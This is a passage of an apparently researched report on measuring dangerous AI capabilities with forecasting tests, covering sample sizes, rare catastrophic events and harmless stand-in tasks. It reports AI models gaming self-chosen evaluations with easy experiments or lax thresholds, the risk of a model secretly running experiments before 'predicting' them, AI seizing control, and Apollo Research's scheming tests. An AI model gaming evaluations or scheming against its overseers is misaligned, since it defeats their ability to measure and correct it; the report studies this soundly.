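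The models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a simple rule that gave every experiment the success rate seen with the other six papers, so the forecasts identified to some extent which experiments would pass. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about equally well after reading only the paper and the five proposals, so the original model's work on the code and related literature made no measurable difference to its forecasts.

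A model that chooses its own questions can game the evaluation by proposing experiments with obvious results or by setting thresholds that are easy to pass. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea and all four results supported it. The three that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests than the two Claude models, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% of the Claude models'.

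Kanke dealt with this by having every model forecast the results of all the experiments, including those that other models proposed. On this common set, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.179 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 0.216. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, this comparison is more informative than each model's score on its own proposals.

The rankings were less impressive. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model had written down first would have worked about as well. The judges were AI models that had seen the results, and there was no human comparison, so these figures are weaker evidence than the forecasts of whether the models have good research judgement.

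*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well models and people improve a result through a series of experiments, for example by finding better data for training a language model. Both decide what to try, but Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for them, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each run allows up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

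The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match a person:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours of computing the expert needs}}{\text{hours of computing the model needs}}$$

Both numbers are the time taken to reach the same score, which is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert reaches it after 40 hours and the model after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, show no such acceleration.

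A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that AI research as a whole would go 2.3 times as fast, because the test supplies the problem and a quick, reliable way to measure progress, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. An AI model that classified 540 of the models' final solutions found none with a component new to the literature, and the human experts had produced none either.

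TasteVal runs each experiment after the model proposes it, so nobody knows the outcome in advance. The team also designed the tasks so that the best achievable score is far above what the experts reached. But every model gets the same eight tasks, and a developer who obtained them could train on them, so the team keeps them private.

In a further test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Those results were already in the team's files, so this part relied on secrecy alone. It is still useful for anyone designing a prediction task because the team measured how much chance affects the results. Without that measurement, evaluators may blame a model for errors that no forecaster could have avoided. The team repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211. Predicting that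 the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.608. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

### Cost, delay and closeness to the danger

The three fields that most concern developers differ a great deal in how easily evaluators can produce new answers.

| Field and example | Cost | Time to a result | Closeness to the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
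| Software security: unknown flaws in OpenBSD | Under $20,000 for about a thousand runs | Often minutes once the model reports a flaw | Very close, if the model also writes a working attack |
| Biology: protein binders | Up to $10,000 of computing for a single target, plus laboratory work | Weeks | Indirect: a skill useful in medicine and possibly in weapons |
| Biology: the Active Site trial | Eight weeks of work by 153 people in a fully equipped laboratory | Eight weeks, then six months to publication | Close to an amateur's laboratory work, but with a harmless virus |
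| AI research: rTaste | About $3 to $5 per experiment | Minutes of computing | Close, but on a small scale |

Laboratory measurements can be fast. Twist Bioscience reports in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* that testing 1,260 designs took under three weeks. Adaptyv Bio reports that it could produce 95% of the proteins, so few designs were lost before measurement. Even so, Anthropic published the results four months after deciding who should have access to Mythos Preview.

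AI research suits the design best. The experiments run on computers that developers already have, and a program can score many of them. Evaluators can repeat an experiment to see how much the result varies, which is expensive with proteins and almost impossible with a group of novices. Each question works only once, but a new one costs only a few dollars. Evaluators also don't need to replace the dangerous activity with a safer one, because ordinary AI research is itself what could speed up the development of more capable models.

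If an experiment is easy to run, a model with access to a computer may be able to run it before giving its "prediction". This problem is mostly absent in biology. Running the experiment first is fine if the evaluators want to know how well the model does research, but it ruins a test of foresight. Jaffe and Sherburn blocked the commands that the tested model could have used to run experiments.

Small experiments also may not represent the work that matters most. Each experiment in rTaste had at most 45 minutes on one chip, and TasteVal allows 40 hours. Companies train their leading models on many thousands of chips, and an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one. A company could test its model's predictions about large experiments it already plans to run. Those results would be closer to the ability in question, but the company would choose the experiments, run them and report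 the scores. Outsiders would have to trust the company unless it had publicly committed to the forecasts.

Outsiders can at least afford the small experiments. By Kanke's figures, proposing and running all 415 cost roughly $1,600, not counting the cost of the AI models that judged them. A university or a government institute could repeat this every month with new papers, and would need only access to the model from the developer.

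## How long results take and how many are needed

How long evaluators have to wait for results from future-resolving tasks depends on how quickly each task resolves and how many resolved tasks the comparison needs. A single working attack on a well-defended program can demonstrate a capability in an afternoon, but showing that one model forecasts slightly better than another can take months, even with hundreds of questions open at once.

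### The time available before a release

Companies usually test their models in days or weeks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the large AI companies in the forum. Automated benchmarks take a few days. For a model close to a threshold, tests of the particular skills an attacker would need take a few days to a couple of weeks. Uplift trials are so much work that the forum suggests running them periodically to track the general risk, instead of for every release.

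The European Union also ties testing to the release date. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to fully assessing a model's most serious risks before putting it on the European market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by then. Independent evaluators normally have to take part, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for models already shown to be comparably safe and for companies that can't find suitable evaluators. Signing is optional, but companies must still comply with the law behind the code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

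New models now arrive every couple of months. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compared ten models in October, most of which had come out since 1 July.

Mythos Preview had a similarly short schedule. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and the company published its results 42 days later, on 7 April. If evaluators had recorded the model's forecasts on 24 February, ForecastBench's preliminary ranking would have been ready in early March, since it requires at least 225 resolved dataset questions, which typically takes about 10 days. The main ranking requires 50 days and would have arrived on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic published. In practice, the main ranking takes longer because ForecastBench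 sets questions only every two weeks. Bastani and colleagues explain that GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, first took part on 31 August and was due to join the main ranking on 20 October.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose 50 days because its analysis showed that shorter periods gave unreliable estimates. Rankings can still change after 50 days. Dominus reports that only about 70% of the forecasters in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

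Market questions are especially slow to resolve. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, looked at two sets of ForecastBench questions from the autumn of 2025. About five months later, only around 100 of the 250 market questions in each set had resolved. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, 57 had resolved by August 2026.

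### How many questions separate two forecasters

Suppose two models forecast the same questions, and for each question we subtract one model's Brier score from the other's. Let $\delta$ be the true average difference and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from one question to the next. The average over $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need

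$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the test's power. If $\sigma$ is 0.15 and the true difference is 0.02, $n$ is 441. Halving the difference to 0.01 quadruples the number, to 1,764.

Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates a gap of 0.017 with about a year of progress. The following table uses a gap of 0.016 for two models released a year apart, and a sixth of that for two released two months apart.

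| True difference in Brier score | $\sigma = 0.065$ | $\sigma = 0.15$ | $\sigma = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83 | 441 | 1,764 |
| 0.016 (a year of progress) | 129 | 689 | 2,756 |
| 0.01 | 331 | 1,764 | 7,056 |
| 0.0027 (two months of progress) | about 4,700 | about 25,000 | about 99,000 |

No forecasting test available today could reliably distinguish a model from a predecessor two months older if the newer model had improved only at the average rate. Progress is uneven, though, and a release that made a big jump would be easier to detect.

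The 0.15 is an assumption, and the right value depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. The 0.065 is roughly the standard deviation implied by Dominus's interval for the difference between the superforecasters and the market price. The superforecasters had seen an earlier price and often stayed close to it, so the differences were small. Two models that reason independently would probably differ more. Evaluators can estimate $\sigma$ from an earlier round before deciding how many questions to ask.

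Comparing two models takes far fewer questions when both answer the same ones, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. Murphy ran several versions of a forecasting system repeatedly and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and the choice of version for only 2.7%. On Murphy's figures, comparing two versions would take nearly three times as many questions per version if each answered different ones.

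Most of the remaining variation arose because the system searched and reasoned differently on each attempt. Evaluators can reduce this variation without waiting for more events by running each model several times on every question and averaging its forecasts. Murphy's system improved by 1.2 points on the Brier Index when it averaged five attempts instead of using one. The score then applies to the averaged system, which costs five times as much to run.

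### Questions that resolve together

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but one election or one disease outbreak can decide many of them at once. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, evaluators have to multiply the number needed by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 441 questions become 1,235.

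ForecastBench includes questions about temperatures at French weather stations. Murphy found an average correlation of 0.93 between the temperatures at different stations. If the differences between two models' scores were as strongly correlated, the factor for 20 stations would be 18.7, and the 20 questions would give little more information than one. The correlation between score differences is probably lower, because much of the correlation between temperatures comes from the seasons, which any forecaster can take into account. But a warm week would still help whichever model had predicted warmer weather across France.

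Several forecasts about one quantity can have the same problem. Murphy's 400 questions produced 791 outcomes because many were about the same share price or interest rate on more than one date.

Grouping matters just as much in tests of research ability. In Kanke's rTaste, GPT-6 Astra's Brier score was 0.037 better than GPT-6 Luna's. With $\sigma$ at 0.15, 129 independent experiments would be enough to detect this difference. Kanke had 412 results, but they came from seven papers, an average of about 59 each. A correlation of 0.05 within each paper would raise the number needed to about 500.

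More experiments on the same papers would hardly help, because experiments on $k$ papers can never be worth more than $k/\rho$ independent questions, which here is $7/0.05 = 140$. Adding papers would help far more, and it would be cheap at a few dollars per experiment.

### Parity, uplift and perfect scores

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed, based on four tests, that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Each test compared an AI system with the superforecasters and produced a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one by chance if the two were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All were well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute called the systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

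A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there isn't enough data to tell them apart. To support a claim of parity, the institute would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01, and show that the plausible range for the difference lies entirely within it. With $\sigma$ at 0.15, this would take about 1,900 questions even if the forecasters were exactly equal.

The number of human forecasts limits this comparison. Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from 57 resolved market questions, and the other half from 521 dataset questions. In April 2026, the plausible range for the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions was 76.3 to 85.8. Collecting more AI forecasts can't narrow that range, but the new round of superforecasts the institute planned for the autumn should.

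Metaculus got a similar result from a more direct comparison. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The AI team scored 1.25 points lower on Metaculus's scale, with a plausible range from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 higher and a p-value of 0.247. Metaculus warns that this "should not be confused with a tie". Judging by the width of the range, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions.

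*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the AI teams trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in the four earlier seasons. The apparent decline may not be real, because each season's range was about 20 points wide, and Metaculus thinks the true gap could have been 15 points throughout. The recent improvement is much clearer, because the latest range doesn't overlap with the previous season's.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a finding of "no significant difference" usually lets a release go ahead, and running a small test is the easiest way to get one. Evaluators should therefore ask how large an increase in danger the result can rule out.

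The Active Site laboratory trial shows how much this matters. About 6.6% of the participants without language models completed the three central tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed

$$n = 2.8^2 \times \frac{0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.132 \times 0.868}{0.066^2} \approx 317$$

people in each group. They had 77 and 76, which gave them a chance of less than 30%. The trial was therefore likely to miss a doubling. A larger trial needn't take longer, since people can work at the same time, but it needs four times the laboratory space and supervision. A more common outcome requires fewer people. For the difference the researchers saw in growing cells, 55.3% against 68.8%, about 200 per group would be enough.

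Small samples also limit what can be concluded from a perfect score. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in SCONE-bench. This puts its true success rate on such contracts above about 78% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 78% success rate would still exploit all 12 about 5% of the time ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$). Showing that the rate is above 95% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. This limit hardly matters when the aim is to show that a model has a dangerous capability, because an attacker who succeeds four times out of five is already dangerous.

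Ruling out a capability is much harder. Twelve failures in 12 tasks are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. After 299 failures in a row, the rate could still be just under 1%, and an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in one of about a thousand runs. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding it, 100 runs would have missed it about 90% of the time.

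### Comparing models that answered different questions

Many of the questions a model answered have resolved by the time its successor arrives, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts ForecastBench scores for question difficulty.

For market questions, the adjustment just subtracts the market's error. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does much the same for human forecasters, using the crowd's median forecast at the time. For dataset questions, the institute relies on a statistical model of a kind that Murphy writes as

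$$s_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is forecaster $i$'s score on question $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ reflects the forecaster's skill, $\gamma_j$ reflects the question's difficulty and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck.

Suppose model A has an average Brier score of 0.10 on the spring questions and model B has 0.14 on the autumn ones. An older model, C, answered both sets and scored 0.12 in spring and 0.18 in autumn. The autumn questions therefore seem 0.06 harder. Subtracting this from B's score gives 0.08, so B looks like a better forecaster than A.

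But by the autumn, C's knowledge of the world was half a year more out of date. If that accounts for 0.02 of its decline, the autumn questions were only 0.04 harder, and B is no better than A. Without a correction for this, each new generation of models would look better than it is. Dominus reports that the institute stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

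In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted scores. However, the adjustment works less well when forecasters have few questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had none in common, so their comparison depended entirely on other models that linked the two sets of questions. For this reason, Good Judgment objects that the comparison is extrapolated rather than head-to-head.

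The published index can also change when nobody's forecasts do. It includes the market's average Brier score, which changes as more questions resolve and rose by about 37% between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over that period, although they had made their forecasts two years earlier and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. If a company had promised stricter safeguards for any model scoring above 78, the same forecasts would have crossed the threshold in April but not in August. The company could avoid this by basing the threshold on the adjusted score.

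Even the adjusted score depends somewhat on the mix of questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is uncertain, so a model that gets more of those questions has an advantage. The gap between the most and least favourable groups of questions was 0.035, or 0.013 among the strongest forecasters. For the superforecasters, correcting for the mix changed the score by only 0.0006, but a new model tested on a few hundred questions could have a less balanced set.

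### Quicker ways to score a forecast

Evaluators can shorten the wait by asking about events next week, but many questions with short deadlines are either almost impossible or very easy. Share prices move nearly at random, and Murphy's system scored 49.6 on them, when answering 50% every time would have scored 50. The very easy questions include 20 about whether a disease would get its first vaccine and 20 about whether violence or unrest in a country would increase more than tenfold, none of which resolved "yes" within three months. Such questions add to the total but do little to separate good forecasters from poor ones. Questions with short deadlines also don't test the ability to foresee how a long project will turn out, which may matter more for judging whether a model could plan one.

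*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the wait by asking about a computer game. Each model reads a report on the first 60 turns of Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and forecasts later outcomes, such as how much money a civilisation will have. The software plays out the rest of the game, so the answers are available immediately. The evaluators can also replay a game many times from the same point and score a forecast against how often the event happens, which would remove much of the luck.

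But skill at the game is only a rough guide to skill at forecasting real events. Across 30 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. Lee and colleagues caution that the computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, unlike human adversaries. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions also come from only 11 games. If questions from the same game had a correlation of even 0.02, the full set would provide as much information as fewer than 500 independent questions.

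Evaluators can score logical consistency checks without knowing the outcomes. If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, at least one forecast must be wrong. Evaluators can generate thousands of such checks and score them the same day.

A forecaster can pass consistency checks without being accurate. One that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance passes the simplest check, but its forecasts carry no information. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making a model's forecasts consistent. One method, which used a language model without special training, removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. The paper's own method left between a tenth and a fifth of the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by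 9.3%, more than any alternative. Ranking the methods by consistency alone would have put the most accurate one behind one that reduced accuracy. The checks are better for finding faults in a forecaster than for estimating how capable it is.

Another option is to score a model's forecasts against people's forecasts before the outcome is known, as ForecastBench originally did for open market questions. This gives a score the next day, but it assumes that the crowd is right. If a model gives an event a 10% chance and the crowd gives it 30%, the model gets an error of 0.04. But if the true chance is 10%, the model's expected Brier score against the outcome is 0.04 better than the crowd's. The method therefore fails for the models that evaluators most need to identify, because it gives a model a worse score the further it surpasses the crowd. It can still show that a weak model has caught up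 with ordinary forecasters.

New laboratory experiments usually have no crowd to compare with, and recruited experts may be a poor substitute, as they were in the study by Wen and colleagues.

Backtests come closest to the real task. Wang, Wang and Deng built one from 287 questions about events that had already resolved. An automated system wrote most of the questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. AI agents could search an archive of older pages and a filtered version of the live web. The system can write new questions for any past date that its news archive covers, so evaluators can replace the set when newer models have training data from after July.

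In return, evaluators give up the guarantee that nobody had the answers. When the team reviewed 3,087 pages again more thoroughly, it judged that 14 pages the filter had let through disclosed later information. The team argues that the models didn't know the outcomes from training, because the best scored only 55 without search. That makes widespread memorisation unlikely, but a model could remember a few outcomes and still score 55.

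A backtest needs as many questions as a live test. The five best models scored between 57 and 58 on the Brier Index, a difference of up to about 0.0085 in Brier score. With $\sigma$ at 0.15, distinguishing two models that far apart would take around 2,400 questions. In a backtest, evaluators can write all the questions at once and don't have to wait for them to resolve, but questions about the same few months will often depend on the same events.

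Murphy points out that the best way to validate a backtest would be to check whether it ranks systems in the same order as a live test. ForecastBench accepted only two versions of a system per fortnight and took 50 days to return results, so Murphy considered a full comparison infeasible. Evaluators with their own supply of questions could build up the comparison gradually by giving every new model both kinds of test.

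### Continuing the test after release

If the results won't arrive before the release, evaluators can record the model's responses beforehand and score them as the answers come in. This is compatible with the European Union's code, whose signatories commit to a full assessment before release, lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, and monitoring once it is on the market. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking what models can do.

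A late result is useful only if the company can still act on it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model, but once it has published the weights it can't recall them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, being able to reverse a release helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. A model that can act on its own or that thieves might steal could also cause harm before release, while only the company's staff are using it.

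A company can reduce the risk by starting with safeguards strong enough for the most capable model it thinks it might have. The forum reports that some developers do this, giving access to a limited group while testing continues. The delay then mainly affects the company and its customers.

Evaluators who see new results every night may be tempted to stop as soon as a difference looks significant. If they test five times at the 5% level as the data accumulates, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. They can avoid this by fixing the test dates in advance and using a stricter level for each test. They should also repeat the evaluation with fresh questions when better tools appear.

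Late results can at least inform the decision about the next model. If releases are two months apart, the 50-day results for one model would be ready shortly before its successor is released. The company could then argue that the successor is not significantly better than a model it has already released safely. A chain of such arguments is dangerous because each improvement may be too small to detect while the total becomes large. After six releases, the newest model may be a year ahead of the first, even though no single comparison showed a significant difference. Evaluators should therefore also compare every new model with the same older one, using the same questions and giving both models web search.

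## Whether the events bear on catastrophe

Evaluators could get prompt results on thousands of questions and still learn little about danger if the questions are about share prices and the weather. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, a useful event has to meet three conditions:

1. It resolves soon enough to affect a decision about the model.
2. It occurs often enough for luck to average out.
3. Success depends on the dangerous ability, whether success means predicting the event or bringing it about.

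| Event | Resolves soon | Occurs often | Success depends on the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a newly published software flaw | Often within months | Yes | Hardly, for a forecaster |
| A disease outbreak kills thousands | No | No | Hardly |
| Terrorists use a biological agent | No | About once a year | Hardly, for a forecaster |
| Someone misuses an AI model and gets caught | Within months | Yes | Partly |
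| A laboratory experiment succeeds | Within weeks | As often as evaluators can pay for it | Partly, because the experiment is harmless |
| An AI research experiment succeeds | Within hours | Yes | Largely, but on a small scale |

Attacks on newly published flaws are the most promising of the events that evaluators don't arrange themselves. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws whose first known use by attackers was in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to known use was 80 days. Evaluators could ask a model every week which of the latest flaws attackers will use within three months.

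But attackers newly exploited only about one flaw for every 70 newly published, and they choose flaws largely according to what they want to break into. A third of the 495 exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. A forecaster probably gains more from knowing that attackers often target WordPress plugins than from knowing how to attack one. The lists of exploited flaws also differ. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495, but the US government's list included only 12 of those 61, so evaluators would have to specify in advance which list they will use.

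Biological attacks are much rarer, and counts of them vary with the definition. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year, including hoaxes and threats. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, and *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* reports 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. Of the 42 incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States were fatal, killing five people.

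In both fields, events become rarer as they get closer to catastrophe. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), reports that attackers used 90 zero-days in 2025. It links nine of them to groups seeking money, and two of those nine to operations that ended in ransomware. In biology, there are dozens of incidents, one with deaths, and none that killed thousands, which is the kind that Anthropic's thresholds are meant to prevent.

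### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%. If the event happens in a given year, the odds that the first forecaster is right double. If it doesn't happen, the odds that the second is right rise by about 1%, because the second forecaster thought that outcome slightly more likely than the first did.

If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is the rival forecast, the average number of independent question-years needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of $p$ is about

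$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}.$$

A question-year is one question about whether an event will happen in one year. Telling a 2% risk from a 1% risk takes about 765 question-years ($n$). At a 2% risk, the event would happen about 15 times in that many question-years, so if the event is a catastrophe, it takes about 15 catastrophes to learn that the risk was 2% and not 1%.

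| True chance per year | Rival forecast | Question-years needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 67 |
| 10% | 1% | 21 |
| 2% | 1% | 765 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 7,700 |

Large errors are easier to detect. If the true risk is 10% and a forecaster says 1%, about 21 question-years are enough to detect the error. But two forecasts could have very different policy implications and still be impossible to tell apart in practice. A forecast of 2% a year implies twice as many expected deaths as a forecast of 1%, but the expected difference in their Brier scores is only $(0.02-0.01)^2 = 0.0001$.

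A short record will usually favour a forecaster who underestimates the risk. If the annual risk is 2%, there is an 82% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, and a forecaster who said 1% would then have a slightly better score than one who said 2%. Asking about many kinds of catastrophe at once would provide evidence faster, but nobody could list 765 unrelated kinds, since one war could cause several of them.

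Forecasting researchers know about this problem. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 paper in which Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, who ran the research that identified superforecasters, agreed that nobody knew how to design a tournament for probabilities below 1%. The two later quarrelled over how much this matters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments superforecasters won deliberately used questions on events that experts had given a probability between 10% and 90%. They expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but say that nobody knows how quickly.

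Evaluators can at least put an upper limit on the risk when an event has never happened. If it has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. None of the bioterrorism incidents recorded in the 43 years from 1972 to 2014 killed more than five people. By the same rule, the annual chance of a deadlier attack could have been as high as 7%. It would take 300 years without such an attack to bring that limit below 1%. Those years would also have to resemble the present, and we can't learn what people can do with today's AI models from the years before 2015.

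### Foreseeing an attack and carrying one out

Even a perfect forecast of an attack wouldn't show that the forecaster could carry one out. Suppose a model correctly predicts that ransomware will shut down a hospital next month. That forecast requires information about how often such attacks happen and how well hospitals defend themselves, but not the ability to write ransomware, so an insurance analyst could make it too.

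Conversely, a skilled virologist may be unable to predict whether terrorists will attempt an attack this year. That depends on who wants to, who can and whether the police stop them, and technical knowledge helps only in judging who can.

Scientific forecasts might seem a better test of technical ability. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the events come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, from widely read AI papers, and from records on AI benchmarks. The models had to predict whether each advance would happen, which of four technical approaches would achieve it and when it would appear. They also had to propose their own way of achieving it.

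GPT-5.4, the best of six models at choosing the approach, was right 79.2% of the time on events after its knowledge cutoff, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% on predicting whether advances would happen at all, about the same as a coin toss, and none of the other models did much better.

One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that they wouldn't, because the claim was so new and specific, but they did. The team then asked about an altered version, in which the drug doesn't strengthen the painkilling effect. GPT-5.4 predicted that researchers would show this, which the team also marked wrong.

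Questions like these may be a poor measure of foresight. GPT-5.4 did no better on events from before its cutoff, scoring about 50%, although its training data probably covered many of them. The altered questions are also hard to score with confidence, since another laboratory could have found what the altered version describes. CUSP is mostly a backtest, so its scores depend on accurate cutoffs. It also has a small set of questions about the future, the Time Capsule, which avoids that problem, but the team doesn't use it to measure accuracy.

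On a sample of 100 AI advances, people given the same evidence as the older GPT-4o were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for the model. This suggests that the questions are answerable, though the people took the test after many of the events and may have remembered some despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

Even so, a model can know a lot about how something might work and still be a poor judge of whether it will happen. A developer who used forecasting scores to decide whether a model could help with dangerous research would be reassured by GPT-5.4's 49.1% but not by its 79.2%. Choosing from four options is also much easier than doing the research. When the models had to propose their own approach, GPT-5.4 averaged about 5 out of 10, and only 3.3 for how closely its proposals matched what the researchers had done. But a criminal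 could use any method that works, even if it differs from the researchers'.

Predicting the results of specific experiments is closer to a dangerous ability than predicting the news is. If only one of ten laboratory procedures works, a model that can predict which one saves its user up to nine failed attempts, but someone still has to carry out the procedure.

### Why nobody can run the most relevant experiments

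Evaluators cannot give a model to amateurs to see whether it helps one of them cause a pandemic. This would be the most direct test, but a positive result would be the catastrophe the test was meant to warn of. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) therefore recommends safer substitutes for testing whether models help with biological weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.

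Stopping just before the release of a pathogen would remove only part of the danger. The evaluators would still have made a weapon, which could leak or be stolen, and their records would be instructions for making another. They would also have taught the participants how to make one.

Another problem is that a fully realistic test of whether an AI system could seize control from people would have to give the system a real opportunity to do so. If it succeeded, the evaluators might be unable to publish the result.

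Software is the main exception. Evaluators can install their own copy of an operating system, let a model break into it, and then wipe the machine. The attack is the same one a criminal would use, but it has no victim. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) contrasts this with biology, where a user has to obtain materials and equipment and then make the procedure work by hand. SecureBio therefore expects danger in biology to increase gradually, with no single clear threshold to test for. Even in software, though, breaking into one machine falls far short of disabling a country's electricity supply, which no evaluator can try.

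### Harmless stand-ins

The usual reply is to test the same skills on a harmless task, as the Active Site trial and Anthropic's protein project did. Such tasks can meet all three conditions reasonably well, provided success on the harmless task predicts success on the harmful one.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check this. Researchers would describe many tasks by their features, calculate how similar the tasks are, and test whether performance on a stand-in predicts performance on other safe tasks at a given level of similarity. The team suggests requiring an $R^2$ above 0.25, measured on data not used to fit the prediction, before applying the results to the harmful task.

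An $R^2$ of 0.25 is a low threshold for a decision about weapons, because the stand-in then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in scores on the other task. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, knowing the stand-in score only reduces that to about 8.7 points. Researchers can also test the prediction on nothing but other harmless tasks, so they have to assume that it still holds between the most dangerous task they are willing to run and the one they are worried about.

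Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) gives an example of stand-ins that didn't work well. In May 2024 Apollo, an AI safety organisation, wrote tests for two skills it thought a model would need for scheming, meaning deceiving or undermining the people in charge in order to pursue a goal. The skills were reasoning about itself and keeping track of what somebody else knows. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, and it later ran both sets on 22 models, with 100 attempts at each test.

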